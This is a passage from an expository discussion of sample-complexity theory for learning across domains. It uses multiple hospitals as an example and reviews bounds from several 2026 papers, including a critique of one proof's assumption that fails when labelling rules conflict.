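If the comparison also includes hypotheses that fail on a fraction γ of the sources, the factor k becomes 1/γ. For 100 hospitals and γ = 0.1, the requirement falls from 4 million examples to 400,000, because the learner can sample only some of the hospitals. The theorem requires 1/k ≤ γ ≤ 1/4, so it does not apply to three hospitals.

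Even a large amount of source data does not ensure a low target error. In the earlier example, where both stain and cell shape predict the source labels, a rule based on stain remains in the comparison set, so the guarantee allows a target error of 1. Adding a hospital where stain and tumour are related differently would change this, but adding more examples from the same hospitals would not.

*How Many Samples Are Enough for Learning Across Domains?* (Zheng, 2026) derives a requirement for the number of examples per domain. One part of the requirement is inversely proportional to the number of domains, and the other is a fixed minimum that adding domains does not reduce. However, the proof assumes that the best shared classifier fits the training data at least as well as a separate best classifier for each domain, which is false when labelling rules conflict. If two hospitals have identical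 images and opposite labels, separate classifiers can be perfect, while any shared one is wrong half the time on average. The theorem's bound on this gap in error shrinks to 0 as the number of samples grows, so it cannot hold in general.

Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Extending Rademacher Complexity-Based Generalization Theory to Domain Generalization*, treat each domain as a point in a space where distance is measured by W2, the square root of the smallest average squared distance needed to move one distribution onto another. Their bound depends on the curvature of the feature space and on how far any domain can differ from the average of all domains. It assumes that the labelling rule stays the same and that the sources are random draws from the same family as the target. It does not measure the distance to a particular target domain, such as one hospital.

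Dwork and colleagues also ask whether a few labelled target examples would reduce the amount of source data needed. In the worst case, they do not reduce it until there are about d/ε² of them, where ε is the extra error allowed, and that many is enough to learn from the target alone. With d = 1,000 and ε = 0.1, this is on the order of 100,000 examples. Testing a finished classifier takes far fewer labels than learning one, because the sample only has to estimate a single error rate.
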